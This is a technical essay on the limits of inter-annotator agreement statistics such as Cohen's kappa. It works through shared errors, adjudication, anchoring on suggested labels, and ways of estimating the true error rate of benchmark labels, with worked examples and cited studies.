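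| Truly positive items | Raw agreement | Kappa | Wrong labels among items both call positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 4.7% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 10% |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 55% |

In the 5% case, the formula for balanced classes would convert kappa to an accuracy of 75%, when the true figure is 90%. Passonneau and Carpenter mistakenly give a kappa of −0.053 for this case. They use the 90% accuracy where the kappa formula needs the 82% raw agreement, and they compute chance agreement from the true class shares instead of the annotators' labels.

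The last column shows that the fall in kappa reflects a real problem. Of 1,000 items with 5% positives, both annotators call about 50 positive, and nine or ten of those are actually negative. These errors barely change overall accuracy, but a benchmark that uses F1 depends heavily on the items labelled positive.

In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, the model with higher raw agreement between annotators had the lower kappa. Two native speakers labeled models' answers as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of answers from Qwen3-235B, with a kappa of 0.58, and on 83.5% of answers from DeepSeek-V3, with a kappa of 0.72. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 86% for Qwen and 41% for DeepSeek. Qwen hallucinated more, and its obvious fabrications were easy to label.

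*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, lists alternatives that depend less on class balance. Bennett's S treats all labels as equally likely, so it stays at 0.64 in every row of the table. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and rises from 0.64 to 0.76 as positives fall from 50% to 5%. Neither measure indicates a problem with the rare class. An auditor should therefore ask for the full table of the two annotators' labels, which is enough to compute all of these measures.

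### Why thresholds don't certify labels

Many papers interpret kappa with a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Landis and Koch wanted consistent names for kappa values, but called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". In their example, two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of the 149 patients in Winnipeg (43%), for a kappa of about 0.21.

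The table below shows what each name means for accuracy if the classes are balanced and the annotators equally good and independent.

| Name | Lowest kappa | Accuracy of each annotator | Items both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.21 | 73% | 7.3% |
| Moderate | 0.41 | 82% | 3.2% |
| Substantial | 0.61 | 89% | 1.2% |
| Almost perfect | 0.81 | 95% | 0.25% |

Even under these favorable assumptions, an annotator with "almost perfect" agreement can get one label in twenty wrong. That may be good enough for comparing a model at 60% with one at 75%, but not for comparing models at 96% and 97% if the benchmark uses one annotator's labels unchecked. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a textbook page, what counts as good agreement depends on the use. The page also gives a second scale, on which "substantial" becomes "good" and "almost perfect" becomes "very good".

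Researchers still treat the names for kappa ranges, such as "substantial", as proof that labels are accurate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of influences that language models fail to mention, reports a kappa of 0.737 between two annotators and describes this as "establishing a reliable ground truth". By the formula for balanced classes, each annotator would be wrong about 7% of the time. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 and says only that this is in the range conventionally called substantial. The figure comes from 1,500 documents in five of the collection's categories, so it provides no direct evidence about the other categories.

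The word used to describe a level of agreement can also change with the choice of coefficient. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people rated the same 168 images. Their agreement was "fair" by Fleiss's kappa (0.350) but "moderate" by the average weighted kappa between pairs (0.531).

Sampling error makes it harder still to infer accuracy from agreement. A kappa of 0.64 from 100 items in a balanced task has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.79, which corresponds to annotator accuracy between 85% and 94%. Rare classes make the interval wider. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image datasets, reports an alpha of about 0.60 for off-topic images, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.85. For label errors, the alpha was only about 0.42. Experts who check labels can disagree about which ones are wrong, so an audit's judgements also need checking.

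### Shared errors

The most serious problem is *shared errors*, where both annotators give the same wrong label. Two annotators who are each 90% accurate and make errors independently will share an error on 1% of yes/no items. The share can be much higher if something leads both to the same mistake.

Suppose a faulty instruction makes both annotators give the wrong answer on a tenth of the items, half of them "yes" and half "no". They label the other items as before.

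| | Without the faulty instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each annotator | 90% | 81% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 83.8% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy implied by kappa | 90% | 91% |
| Items both get wrong | 1% | 10.9% |

The instruction nearly doubles each annotator's error rate but also raises kappa. The two sets of labels can't reveal the problem, because the shared errors count as agreement. Finding them requires outside evidence, such as an audit sample checked by someone who doesn't rely on the same instruction.

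Faulty instructions are only one reason annotators make the same mistakes. James mentions oversimplified guidelines, tight deadlines that encourage superficial judgements, and groups of experts with similar backgrounds. Hard items also lead to shared mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names. In such a project, a second, similar annotator catches slips of attention but misses many of the hard names.

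Language models that label data are especially prone to shared errors, and Kim and colleagues found that models' mistakes on MMLU were correlated. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared how five models, a non-expert reader and a professional annotation team judged research questions in astronomy. The reader and the team had a kappa of 0.17. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.20 to 0.71, and two leading models from different vendors gave the same label on 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. The models' kappas with the professional team were only 0.17 to 0.26. The models may share a better understanding of the task or a set of common biases, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

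### Easy and hard items

The accuracy formula assumes that every item is equally difficult. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, instead divide items into easy ones, which all annotators label the same way, and hard ones, which each annotator labels as if by flipping a coin. Any item that two annotators disagree on is therefore hard, but they sometimes choose the same label for a hard item by chance, so some of the agreed labels belong to hard items.

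If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 yes/no items and the two labels are equally common, kappa is 0.80. If they always agree on easy items and each flip a fair coin on hard ones, their flips match half the time, so besides the 100 disagreements there are probably about 100 more hard items among the agreements. This gives an estimated 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, with about 11% of the agreed labels (100 of 900) coming from coin flips. Allowing for chance variation in the flips, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate with 95% confidence that this share is at most 13.8%.

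Under these assumptions kappa has a simple meaning. Let E be the share of easy items and q the probability that two coins match. Raw agreement is E + q(1 − E), and chance agreement is also q if easy and hard items have the same mix of labels. Then

κ = (E + q(1 − E) − q) / (1 − q) = E

So kappa estimates the share of easy items, and a kappa of 0.80 means that a fifth of the dataset is guesswork.

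If the hard items do have right answers, coin-flip labels are correct for about half of the 100 hidden ones, which leaves about 50 label errors among the 900 agreed items, or 5.6%. The earlier formula assumes that the two annotators are independent and find all items equally difficult. With the same 90% raw agreement and kappa of 0.80, it gives about 3 items on which both are wrong together, or 0.3% of the agreed labels. The same kappa is thus compatible with error rates that differ by a factor of 18, depending on whether mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated on hard items.

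More annotators help because several random guesses rarely all match. With a third annotator and the same 800 easy items, about 850 items would get unanimous labels, and the 95% limit on the share of coin-flip labels among unanimous labels would fall from 13.8% to 7.7%. With five annotators and 660 unanimous items out of 1,000, the limit is 5%, so the agreed labels are cleaner even though kappa is only about 0.64. Two annotators could reach the same 5% limit only by disagreeing on no more than 33 of 1,000 items, which means a kappa of 0.93.

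Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing models only on agreed items and publishing the estimated noise. For the example with 900 agreed items, they use a very cautious bound to calculate that the coin-flip labels could make two equally good models differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points. The usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, or 1.8 points, which is still larger than many gaps on a leaderboard.

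There is good reason to doubt the model's details, because real items have more than two levels of difficulty and people also make slips on easy ones. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge both problems. To support the assumption that annotators flip coins on difficult items, they report that annotators who marked metaphors in text withdrew some of their own marks when asked again four to eight weeks later. But if a difficult item has a tempting wrong answer that most people choose, annotators agree on the wrong label more often than they would by flipping coins, and the model underestimates the errors.

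Dropping the disputed items has drawbacks too, because it makes the benchmark easier and removes cases where a better model might stand out. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman accept this because they study linguistic categories, where current theory may not determine a right answer for the hard cases. For a mathematics or medical benchmark, it may be better to find the right answers and keep the items.

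### Estimating each annotator's accuracy without a key

With three or more annotators, a comparison of the pairs can show who is more accurate. Consider a balanced yes/no task with independent mistakes. Annotators A and B have a kappa of 0.72, A and C have 0.54, and B and C have 0.48. Each kappa is the product of two unknowns of the form 2p − 1, so multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third isolates A's accuracy:

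(2p_A − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

This gives p_A = 95%, and the other two kappas then give 90% for B and 80% for C, all without knowing any of the correct labels. With only two annotators, there is one equation for two unknowns, so ordinary double labeling isn't enough for this calculation unless the auditor assumes that both annotators are equally accurate.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a general version for patient records whose true answers are unknown. Its model estimates how common each class is and, for each annotator, the probability of giving each label given the true class. This captures an annotator's habits, such as a tendency to say "yes" too often, as well as overall accuracy.

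The fitting procedure starts from a provisional guess at the right answers, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through one item with two possible classes. Class 1 makes up 20% of items and class 2 the other 80%. Annotators A and B choose class 1, and C chooses class 2.

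| | If the truth is class 1 | If the truth is class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items in the class | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A answers "class 1" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B answers "class 1" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C answers "class 2" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives class 2 a probability of 89%, although two of the three annotators voted for class 1. Class 2 is more likely because it is more common, A and B often choose class 1 when it is wrong, and C rarely misses class 1.

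In their main study, Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to the meanings of 45 English words in context. They collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 crowd workers. Each final label cost less than half as much as in an earlier project with trained students. The trained students had often disagreed, with an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of the words. The verb "ask" had an alpha of 0.20, yet the model gave 83% of its sentences a label with a probability of at least 0.99.

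These probabilities depend on the assumption that annotators' mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. Suppose two annotators, each 90% accurate, both say "yes" in a balanced task. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that "yes" is right is 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. If the second annotator repeats the first, the probability is 90%. If 25 annotators share a misunderstanding, the model can assign a wrong answer a probability near 1 and then give those annotators high accuracy estimates because they chose it. Passonneau and Carpenter left item difficulty out to keep the model simple, and they note that including it would increase the uncertainty.

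In their data, for 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the trained annotators chose the meaning "fill or meet a want or need", while crowd workers most often chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". Fitting a model to the crowd's labels doesn't show whether the crowd is right. A later edition of the dictionary removed the crowd's preferred meaning, which suggests that the distinction between the two meanings was faulty.

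The same problem would arise if an auditor applied the method to the seven raters in *Historical Backtesting*. Five are models that mostly agree more with one another than with either human source, so the fitted answers would probably match the models' answers and make the humans appear inaccurate.

### Does agreement limit a model's score?

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, dispute the common claim that a model can't agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. They found the claim in research papers, university lectures and teaching slides. If it were true, a model that matched the agreement between annotators would have solved the benchmark, and any higher score would be suspect. As an example of the claim's practical effects, they cite SimLex-999, a set of word similarity ratings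 whose makers collected new data partly because models had matched the agreement between annotators on older sets.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Two annotators who are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently agree on 82% of yes/no items, because either one can be wrong. A model whose mistakes are independent of theirs also agrees with each annotator on 82% if it is 90% accurate, and on more if it is more accurate. A perfect model agrees with each of them on 90%, because only the annotator can be wrong. A model can exceed 90% only by reproducing some of an annotator's mistakes.

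Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. Two simulated annotators labeled each item "yes" with a probability that depended on a single number describing the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then predicted labels for 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and the annotators. The model's agreement was higher because it always gave the more likely answer, while each annotator's answers varied randomly.

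Richie and colleagues then made the task harder for the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", varied how random their answers were, hid some information from the model and, in half the settings, made its predictions random too. The model still scored above human agreement in 46 of 54 settings, including a fairly realistic one where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61. In the other eight, the model lacked information that the annotators used. Richie and colleagues suggest that this was normal for older systems, which may explain why human agreement looked like a ceiling. They also cite an earlier survey that found 20 real systems above human agreement.

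Some recent papers still describe human agreement as a limit on model performance. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) calls human annotations "a clear upper bound on achievable performance". Its models fell well short of the people. However, the models were compared with the combined human ranking, which matches itself perfectly by definition, so no model could have beaten it, however accurate it was.

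The opposite mistake is to call a model superhuman because it agrees with a combined human label more than individual people agree with each other. A combined label contains less noise than one person's label. If three independent annotators are each 90% accurate on yes/no items, their majority vote is right 97% of the time. A fourth such annotator would agree with that vote on 88% of items, but with any one of the other three on only 82%.

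*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific figures, reports that 93.4% of its AI agent's ratings fall within one point of the average human rating, while two human raters come within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns against reading such a comparison as evidence of superhuman skill.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* allows a fairer comparison between its model judge and human annotators. The judge's weighted kappa with the majority label was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two of the four annotators. Its kappa with each annotator separately was between 0.53 and 0.58, while the average between two annotators was 0.53. By the second measure, the judge agrees with people about as much as they agree with one another, perhaps slightly more.

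A model can also exceed human agreement by learning patterns in the annotators' disagreements, such as one person's overuse of a category. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed that if the training and test labels share such a pattern, a model can learn it and score better than its real performance. They therefore reject the common view that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees usable data. Random disagreement at a lower kappa may do less harm than systematic disagreement at a higher one.

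Low agreement limits how well anyone can verify a model's score. *Historical Backtesting* argues that its human kappa of 0.17 "caps everything", because no judge can be validated against a reference that doesn't exist. A model could still be right about those astronomy questions more often than either human source, but no one could tell from the existing labels.

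## What a second pass and adjudication do to the error rate

Benchmark makers normally compute kappa from the labels annotators gave before adjudication, so it doesn't reflect the changes adjudication makes. A benchmark can therefore have a modest kappa but accurate final labels, or a high kappa but many remaining errors.

For *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021), annotators graded how closely pairs of Finnish texts match in meaning. At least two annotators independently labeled each of 1,175 pairs, and the whole team then settled the conflicts in a meeting. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.41. Individual annotators had matched the settled label 68.7% of the time, for a kappa of 0.62. None of these figures measures the accuracy of the settled labels, which could be much higher. The figures are more informative about the rest of the corpus, where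 most pairs have only one annotator's label. The double-labeled pairs make up only 2.5% of the corpus. If the single labels would match settled labels at the same rate, a team review would change about three in ten of them, though often only in a fine distinction such as a flag for style.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report both annotator agreement and label accuracy for *EHR-BENCH*, a Chinese benchmark of recruitment tasks. Independent annotators had an average kappa of 0.86 on 474 records. The accuracy of the final labels can't be calculated from that figure, but a separate check of 400 labels found 395 correct (98.75%).

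### Two independent labels and an adjudicator

The two independent annotators in the kappa example are each wrong on 10% of yes/no items, so they are both wrong on 1% of items and disagree on 18%. An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time gets a tenth of the disagreements wrong, which adds errors on another 1.8% of all items. The final labels are therefore 97.2% accurate, although the annotators' kappa was only 0.64.

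In general, if each annotator has an error rate q and the adjudicator has an error rate h on disputed items, then

**residual error = q² + 2q(1 − q)h**

In a variation of this example, 5% of the items are traps, which mislead both annotators into the same wrong answer, as the faulty instruction did. The annotators label the other items as before.

| | No traps | 100 traps |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators right | 1,620 | 1,539 |
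| Both annotators wrong | 20 | 119 |
| Annotators disagree | 360 | 342 |
| Disputes the adjudicator gets wrong | 36 | 34 |
| Raw agreement | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Final accuracy | 97.2% | 92.3% |

The traps nearly triple the residual error, from 2.8% to 7.7%, while agreement and kappa rise slightly. An adjudicator who made no mistakes would still leave 119 wrong labels, or 6%.

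Without traps, the adjudicator makes most of the remaining errors, 36 out of 56. The adjudicator's assumed 90% accuracy is probably too high, since disputed items tend to be harder than average. At 75% accuracy, the residual error without traps doubles to 5.5%.

Double review catches more errors when questions have more than two possible answers, because two annotators who are both wrong often choose different answers. The adjudicator must then be able to reject both. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, a senior haematologist saw the two experts' answers side by side and could give a third. Kappa before adjudication was 0.69 for questions that a single document could answer and 0.57 for those that required combining many.

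The haematologist later examined 115 cases in which the AI system under test differed from the final label, and judged the label wrong in 11 of them. By this judgement, at least 2.3% of the 469 labels were still wrong. The figure could be higher because the check left out the items on which the system matched the label. The haematologist had also settled every dispute without a second review, which the paper lists as a limitation, and so was checking their own decisions.

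This design takes about 2.2 judgements per item in the example, compared with one for single labeling.

### A reviewer who sees the first label

It may seem more efficient to show the second person the first label and ask for corrections. Let e be the error rate of the first labels, d the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of good labels that the reviewer spoils. Then

**residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

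If the first annotator is wrong on 10% of items, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 1% of the good labels, the remaining error rate is 4.0% + 0.9% = 4.9%. First-pass error rates can be much higher than 10%. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate of about 30% for one person extracting data from medical studies, counting even small discrepancies. The same reviewer would reduce that to 12.7%.

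Review lowers the error rate only if ed is larger than (1 − e)f, so it can harm a dataset that is already clean. If 1% of labels are wrong, the reviewer above raises the error rate to about 1.4%, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1. A reviewer who ignores the first label and overwrites it doesn't help either. With d at 90% and f at 10%, the error rate stays at 10%, because each final label still depends on one person's judgment.

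Agreement figures from this design are especially misleading, because a reviewer who approved every label without looking would produce a kappa of 1. In the 4.9% example, the reviewer changes only 6.9% of labels, so agreement is 93.1%, and kappa is 0.86 if the classes are balanced. Applied to that agreement rate, the formula for independent annotators gives an accuracy of 96.4% for each person, although the first annotator's accuracy was 90%.

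A second review can leave many labels wrong. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), Winata, Anugraha and colleagues had experts apply DataRubrics, their criteria for judging dataset quality, to 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One expert labeled each paper, and a second reviewed the labels and corrected mistakes. The team then re-annotated 100 data points with the help of answers from GPT-4.1 mini and found that 26% of the labels were still wrong.

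If the first expert was wrong on 40% of the labels and the second didn't change any correct labels to wrong ones, the second caught only about a third of the errors. But the paper doesn't explain how the team chose the 100 data points. If the team picked cases where the model disagreed with the experts, 26% overstates the error rate for the labels as a whole. The figure could also be too low. Many of the errors came from confusing human-written annotations with model-generated ones, and the automatic evaluation made similar mistakes, so a recheck that relied on the model's answers may have missed some.

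### Anchoring on the first label

People tend to stay close to a value they have already seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A reviewer may accept a plausible wrong label that they would not have chosen on their own, which lowers d.

To measure how a first label influences reviewers, researchers can compare them with people who didn't see the label, or vary where the label came from. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) varied the source in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. The task was to mark, for each word in 360 sentences written by learners of English, which word it depends on and the type of relation. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch and another reviewed the result, while two more students reviewed the output of two automatic parsers, Turbo and RBG. This produced three sets of gold labels, and the researchers scored both parsers against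 each set.

| What the reviewers started from | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, score equally well on the human-based labels, but each leads by about four points on labels that started from its own output. Those labels reduce apparent errors by 39% for Turbo and 32% for RBG. Labels that started from the other parser's output also raise a parser's score, though by less, because the two parsers have some tendencies in common.

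The parser-based labels were also worse. A fifth student compared the versions without knowing their source. When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and the human-based label differed, the human-based label was preferred in 74% to 85% of cases. When both parsers had given the answer, this fell to 52% to 58%. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the answers on which several parsers agree and annotating the rest from scratch.

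These reviewers had two months of training and months of practice, and the annotation form required them to approve or correct every word. A reviewer had also checked the human-based labels, so the experiment compares anchoring on a parser with anchoring on a person. It doesn't show how either compares with no anchoring.

In a second experiment, two students annotated 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the versions. Agreement on the full grammatical analysis rose from 88.3% to 90.3%, so review reduced disagreement by only about a sixth. This is a rough measure of what ordinary review achieves, because some remaining disagreements may concern sentences with several defensible analyses, and reviewers may have added new disagreements. But the result doesn't suggest that a reviewer who sees the first label usually catches most errors.

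Anchoring can be stronger on subjective questions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five workers tagged each quote, and a tag counted if three of them chose it. On the main set of 200 quotes, the overlap between the workers' tags and GPT-4's was 40% when the workers hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions and 81% to 87% when they had.

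The experiment also shows that such labels can raise a model's measured performance. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A majority vote among five people didn't remove the effect, because all five had seen the same suggestion. The questions are so subjective that the unassisted labels aren't necessarily right. The study therefore measures how much suggestions change people's labels, but it can't show how many errors they cause.

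Workers were also slower with GPT-4's suggestions, taking 66 to 79 seconds per quote instead of 54, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewing can be almost as tedious as annotating. Having a reviewer check the first label may therefore take nearly as much work as having a second annotator label the item independently.

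Some studies are more favorable to suggestions. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that annotators given suggestions had higher agreement and accuracy than those without. One group accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and another accepted 68% and then 69%. Their trust in the model therefore didn't grow between rounds. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people labeling video accepted only 24% of the model's suggested segments unchanged. They changed the normal/abnormal label in 32% of cases but never deleted a segment.

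Acceptance rates are weak evidence for or against anchoring. A reviewer who accepts 70% of suggestions may be checking carefully if 70% of them are right, but is approving many errors if only half are. The accuracy gain in the German study is better evidence, and it fits with the other experiments in showing that following a good first label improves an inexperienced annotator's work. Following suggestions is still a problem for a benchmark if they come from a model that the benchmark will test, or from a similar one.

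The simplest protection is to collect the second person's judgement before showing them the first label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for inferring attributes of speakers from what they say, similarly withholds a model's suggestions until the annotators have given their own labels, and an expert then re-examines the disagreements. The model was still a useful check. For example, it marked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as relevant to the category "vegetarian", which the annotators had missed.

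Reviewers can also anchor on an annotator's reputation. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* notes that reviewers who go through one annotator's work at a time quickly form an opinion of it, and may then overlook errors or judge good work too harshly. Mixing the annotators' items and hiding their names would make it harder to form such an opinion.

### Reviewing every item again

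Adjudicators never see the errors that both annotators share, so a cautious team might ask a third person to judge every item, including those the annotators agreed on. Suppose this person is also right 90% of the time and doesn't see the earlier labels. The third person settles disputes as before. If they disagree with a label the annotators agreed on, a fourth person with the same accuracy decides.

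Without traps, the extra work adds as many label errors as it removes, because whenever an agreed label is overturned, two people have judged it correct and two equally reliable people have judged it wrong. Of the 1,620 items that both annotators got right, the third person wrongly objects to 162, and the fourth upholds about 16 of those objections. Of the 20 that both got wrong, the third person objects to 18, and the fourth upholds about 16.

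With 100 traps, the error rate stays at 7.7% if the later reviewers fall for them too. If they are right on 90% of the traps, they correct 81 labels and the error rate falls to 3.6%.

| Procedure | Judgements per item | Residual error, no traps | Residual error, 5% traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| Reviewer sees the first label | 2 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| Two independent labels, disputes adjudicated | 2.2 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
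| Every item judged again by people who fall for the traps | 3.1 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Every item judged again by people who usually avoid them | 3.1 | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The second row assumes that the reviewer corrects 60% of ordinary errors, changes 1% of correct labels to wrong ones and gets every trap wrong. All the rows depend on round numbers, but they show that hiring another pair of similar annotators with the same instructions is likely to waste money, because it adds little. A full re-review is worth its cost if the new reviewers know something the original annotators didn't, for instance because they are specialists or have better sources.

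To limit double review in *EHR-BENCH*, Yang and colleagues have one expert review every record, a second review the difficult cases, and a third settle disagreements. Most records therefore get only one expert review, and any mistake the first expert misses in them enters the benchmark. The 98.75% from their final check suggests that this happened rarely, although anchoring could have inflated the figure if the checkers saw the labels.

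The effect of a review also depends on what reviewers are asked to check. For 900 resume-job pairs in *EHR-BENCH*, the label records whether the recruiter was satisfied with the candidate. Reviewers checked whether the benchmark had copied this outcome correctly and whether it applied. Twelve models reached a balanced accuracy of only 52% to 57% on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%, but 84% to 95% on 486 pairs that experts had labeled themselves. The recruiters' decisions may have been inconsistent or based on information missing from the documents. This kind of review can't distinguish between these explanations, and a label can pass it even if no reader could predict that label from the two documents.

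### Items that nobody could settle

Adjudication sometimes ends without an answer, and the team drops the item. The myeloma study dropped 31 of its 500 questions, 29 of them because both experts had abstained. Their instructions required them to abstain when the patient's records didn't clearly support an answer.

The study dropped questions only from the two harder kinds. It began with 200 questions that needed a single document, 200 that required following events over time and 100 that combined several kinds of evidence, and it kept 200, 179 and 90 of them, respectively. The best AI system scored 86.1%, 79.5% and 65.1% on the three kinds of question, so dropping only harder ones raised its average. If it had done as well on the dropped questions as on the others of their kind, it would have scored 79.3% instead of the reported 79.6%.

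That 0.3-point difference is small, but the dropped questions may be harder than others of their kind. Without any assumption about them, the score on all 500 questions could be from 74.7%, if the system failed all 31, to 80.9%, if it answered them all correctly. That range is wider than the system's 3.8-point lead over a model that read as much of the record as would fit.

The best answer to many of these questions may have been that the records don't settle the matter. Dropping such questions means the score doesn't measure whether a model recognizes when there isn't enough evidence, a skill that matters in a hospital. A benchmark maker who drops them should report their number and kind, and could keep them as a separate test of whether models abstain.

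### When a model makes the second pass

*TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) labeled 18,485 pauses in Tamil telephone calls by whether the speaker had finished. A rule supplied the first labels. It marked the speaker as finished if the other person took over, and as unfinished if the pause fell inside one segment of the transcript. One listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The transcriber's segments often contained more than one complete sentence, so a pause inside a segment could come after the speaker had finished.

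Santhoshkumar ran Gemini 3.7 Flash on the audio of all the clips, for less than $7, and used the model's label wherever it differed from the rule's. The estimated accuracy is 99.3% for labels on which the rule and the model agreed and 93.5% for those on which they disagreed. They agreed on 62.3% of the test set, so the overall estimate is 0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%.

Agreement between the rule and the model is informative because they use different evidence and so are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The rule uses the structure of the call and the transcript, while the model uses the sound.

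The exact percentages are less certain. They are consistent with one error among about 135 agreed clips and four among about 62 disputed ones, so one more error among the disputed clips would lower the 93.5% by 1.6 points. Santhoshkumar also used the same 197 clips to choose Gemini from seven candidate models, which biases the results in Gemini's favor. On three clips, all seven models' answers differed from the listener's label, and Santhoshkumar listened again and changed the label to match the models. Those corrections may well be right, but this procedure doesn't find clips on which the listener and the models made the same mistake.

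A model can also help find unreliable annotators. In *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with labels for the features they mention, a language model re-annotated all 5,440 records, and its labels were compared with those from each of 44 annotator accounts. Two accounts had very low agreement with the model, and a manual check confirmed that their users had misunderstood the task. One user had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel.

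The team replaced these annotators' labels with the model's, and kappa between the human labels and the model rose only from 0.687 to 0.693. The two accounts had supplied only 30 records, so replacing their labels could have little effect on kappa for the whole collection. Some of the rise was automatic, because the replacement labels necessarily match the model's.

The most elaborate scheme uses models for most of the labeling and people for the disputes. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) applies it to French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page, and the system accepts any field on which they agree. A person settles the others. A second pair of models and another person do the same, and a final reviewer resolves the differences between the two results.

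Yi tested this on one page with about 380 fields, such as names and addresses.

| Stage | Share of words wrong | Fields a person had to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models alone | 4.4% to 14.1% | none |
| First pair of models and a person | 3.0% | 70 |
| Second pair of models and a person | 0.8% | 100 |
| After the final reviewer | 0.3% | 16 |

People made 186 corrections in all, or about one for every two fields, whereas two independent human annotators would have had to transcribe every field twice. The second layer also caught an entry in which one annotator had accidentally left every field blank. This mistake accounts for part of the 3.0%.

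Two errors remained on the page, both of them shared. In the surname Taibout, a hyphen at a line break looked like a faded letter, and three of the four models read "Taitbout". The first pair of models agreed on this reading, so no person checked it. The second pair disagreed, but the annotator chose "Taitbout", so the two results matched. The accent in Douvillé was so faint that several models and the final reviewer missed it.

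Yi's argument for the scheme assumes that the models make mistakes independently. The paper's formula multiplies the four models' word error rates and predicts about one wrong field in 27,000. In the test, two of 380 were wrong. Part of the gap comes from human mistakes, which the formula leaves out. But people and models both misread the unclear print, so another reader of the same image may not help.

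Yi then used the scheme to label 13,595 fields. The team checked 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models had agreed, one from each column of text, and found no errors. Such a small sample could easily miss an error rate of 1% or 2%. Yi had also discarded the columns on which the models disagreed most, so the published benchmark probably has a smaller share of hard-to-read pages than the directories do.

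## Estimating the accuracy of the final labels

Estimating the accuracy of a benchmark's final labels requires checking them, including the ones nobody disputed. The strongest method is to recheck a random sample. If two people have searched the labels for errors separately, the overlap between their findings gives a weaker estimate. An automatic screen can also support an estimate, once an auditor has measured how often the screen is wrong.

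### A random audit sample

An auditor draws items at random from the finished benchmark and answers each one without seeing its gold label. If the auditor's answer differs from the label, the auditor or a second expert consults the sources and decides which is right. The share of wrong labels in the sample is the estimate of the label error rate e.

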